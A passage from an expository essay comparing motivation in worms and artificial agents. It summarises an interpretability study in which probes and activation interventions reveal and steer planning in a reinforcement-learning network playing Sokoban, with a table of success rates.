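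Worms also share ancestors with us. Their response to effort depended partly on dopamine, as it does in rodents, and their response to hunger depended on a system related to our insulin system. *Serotonin promotes exploitation in complex environments by accelerating decision-making* points out that animals facing similar challenges have similar solutions and also share inherited mechanisms. Worms and people may be alike because intelligent behaviour needs motivation, or because both inherited the same chemistry from a distant ancestor that had to find food.

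### An agent trained without human text

An artificial agent that learns by trial and error needs neither human text nor animal ancestors. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network trained by reward to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The designers gave the network no model of how the game works and no planning procedure.

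The researchers used probes on the network's activations to predict where it would later move and which way it would push each box. The predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network sometimes started with an obvious route that wouldn't work and replaced it with a longer one that did. When the researchers made it wait for five moves before acting, its plans improved.

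They then tested whether these plans controlled its behaviour. They designed levels that had a short route and a long one, and the network normally took the short one. They added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and a pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, compared with when they added random patterns of similar strength.

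| Route and added pattern | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, learned pattern | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random pattern | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, learned pattern | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random pattern | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Changing one layer of the network was enough, unlike in the language model that Arghal and colleagues studied in mazes. The network's planning is better evidence of convergence than a language model's answers about its motives, because the network had no human examples to copy. It apparently learned to plan because planning earned more reward.

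But planning is only part of motivation. When the researchers changed the network's route, it still delivered the boxes, so they hadn't changed its goal. Its designers had set that goal by rewarding delivery. The network also solved only one kind of puzzle, so unlike Simon's animal, it never had to choose between competing needs. The case for convergence would be stronger if an agent rewarded only for surviving in a varied world developed separate, lasting states that worked like hunger and curiosity.

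Sokoban is also very hard to play without planning. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a small version of Pac-Man and in a different type of network, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.
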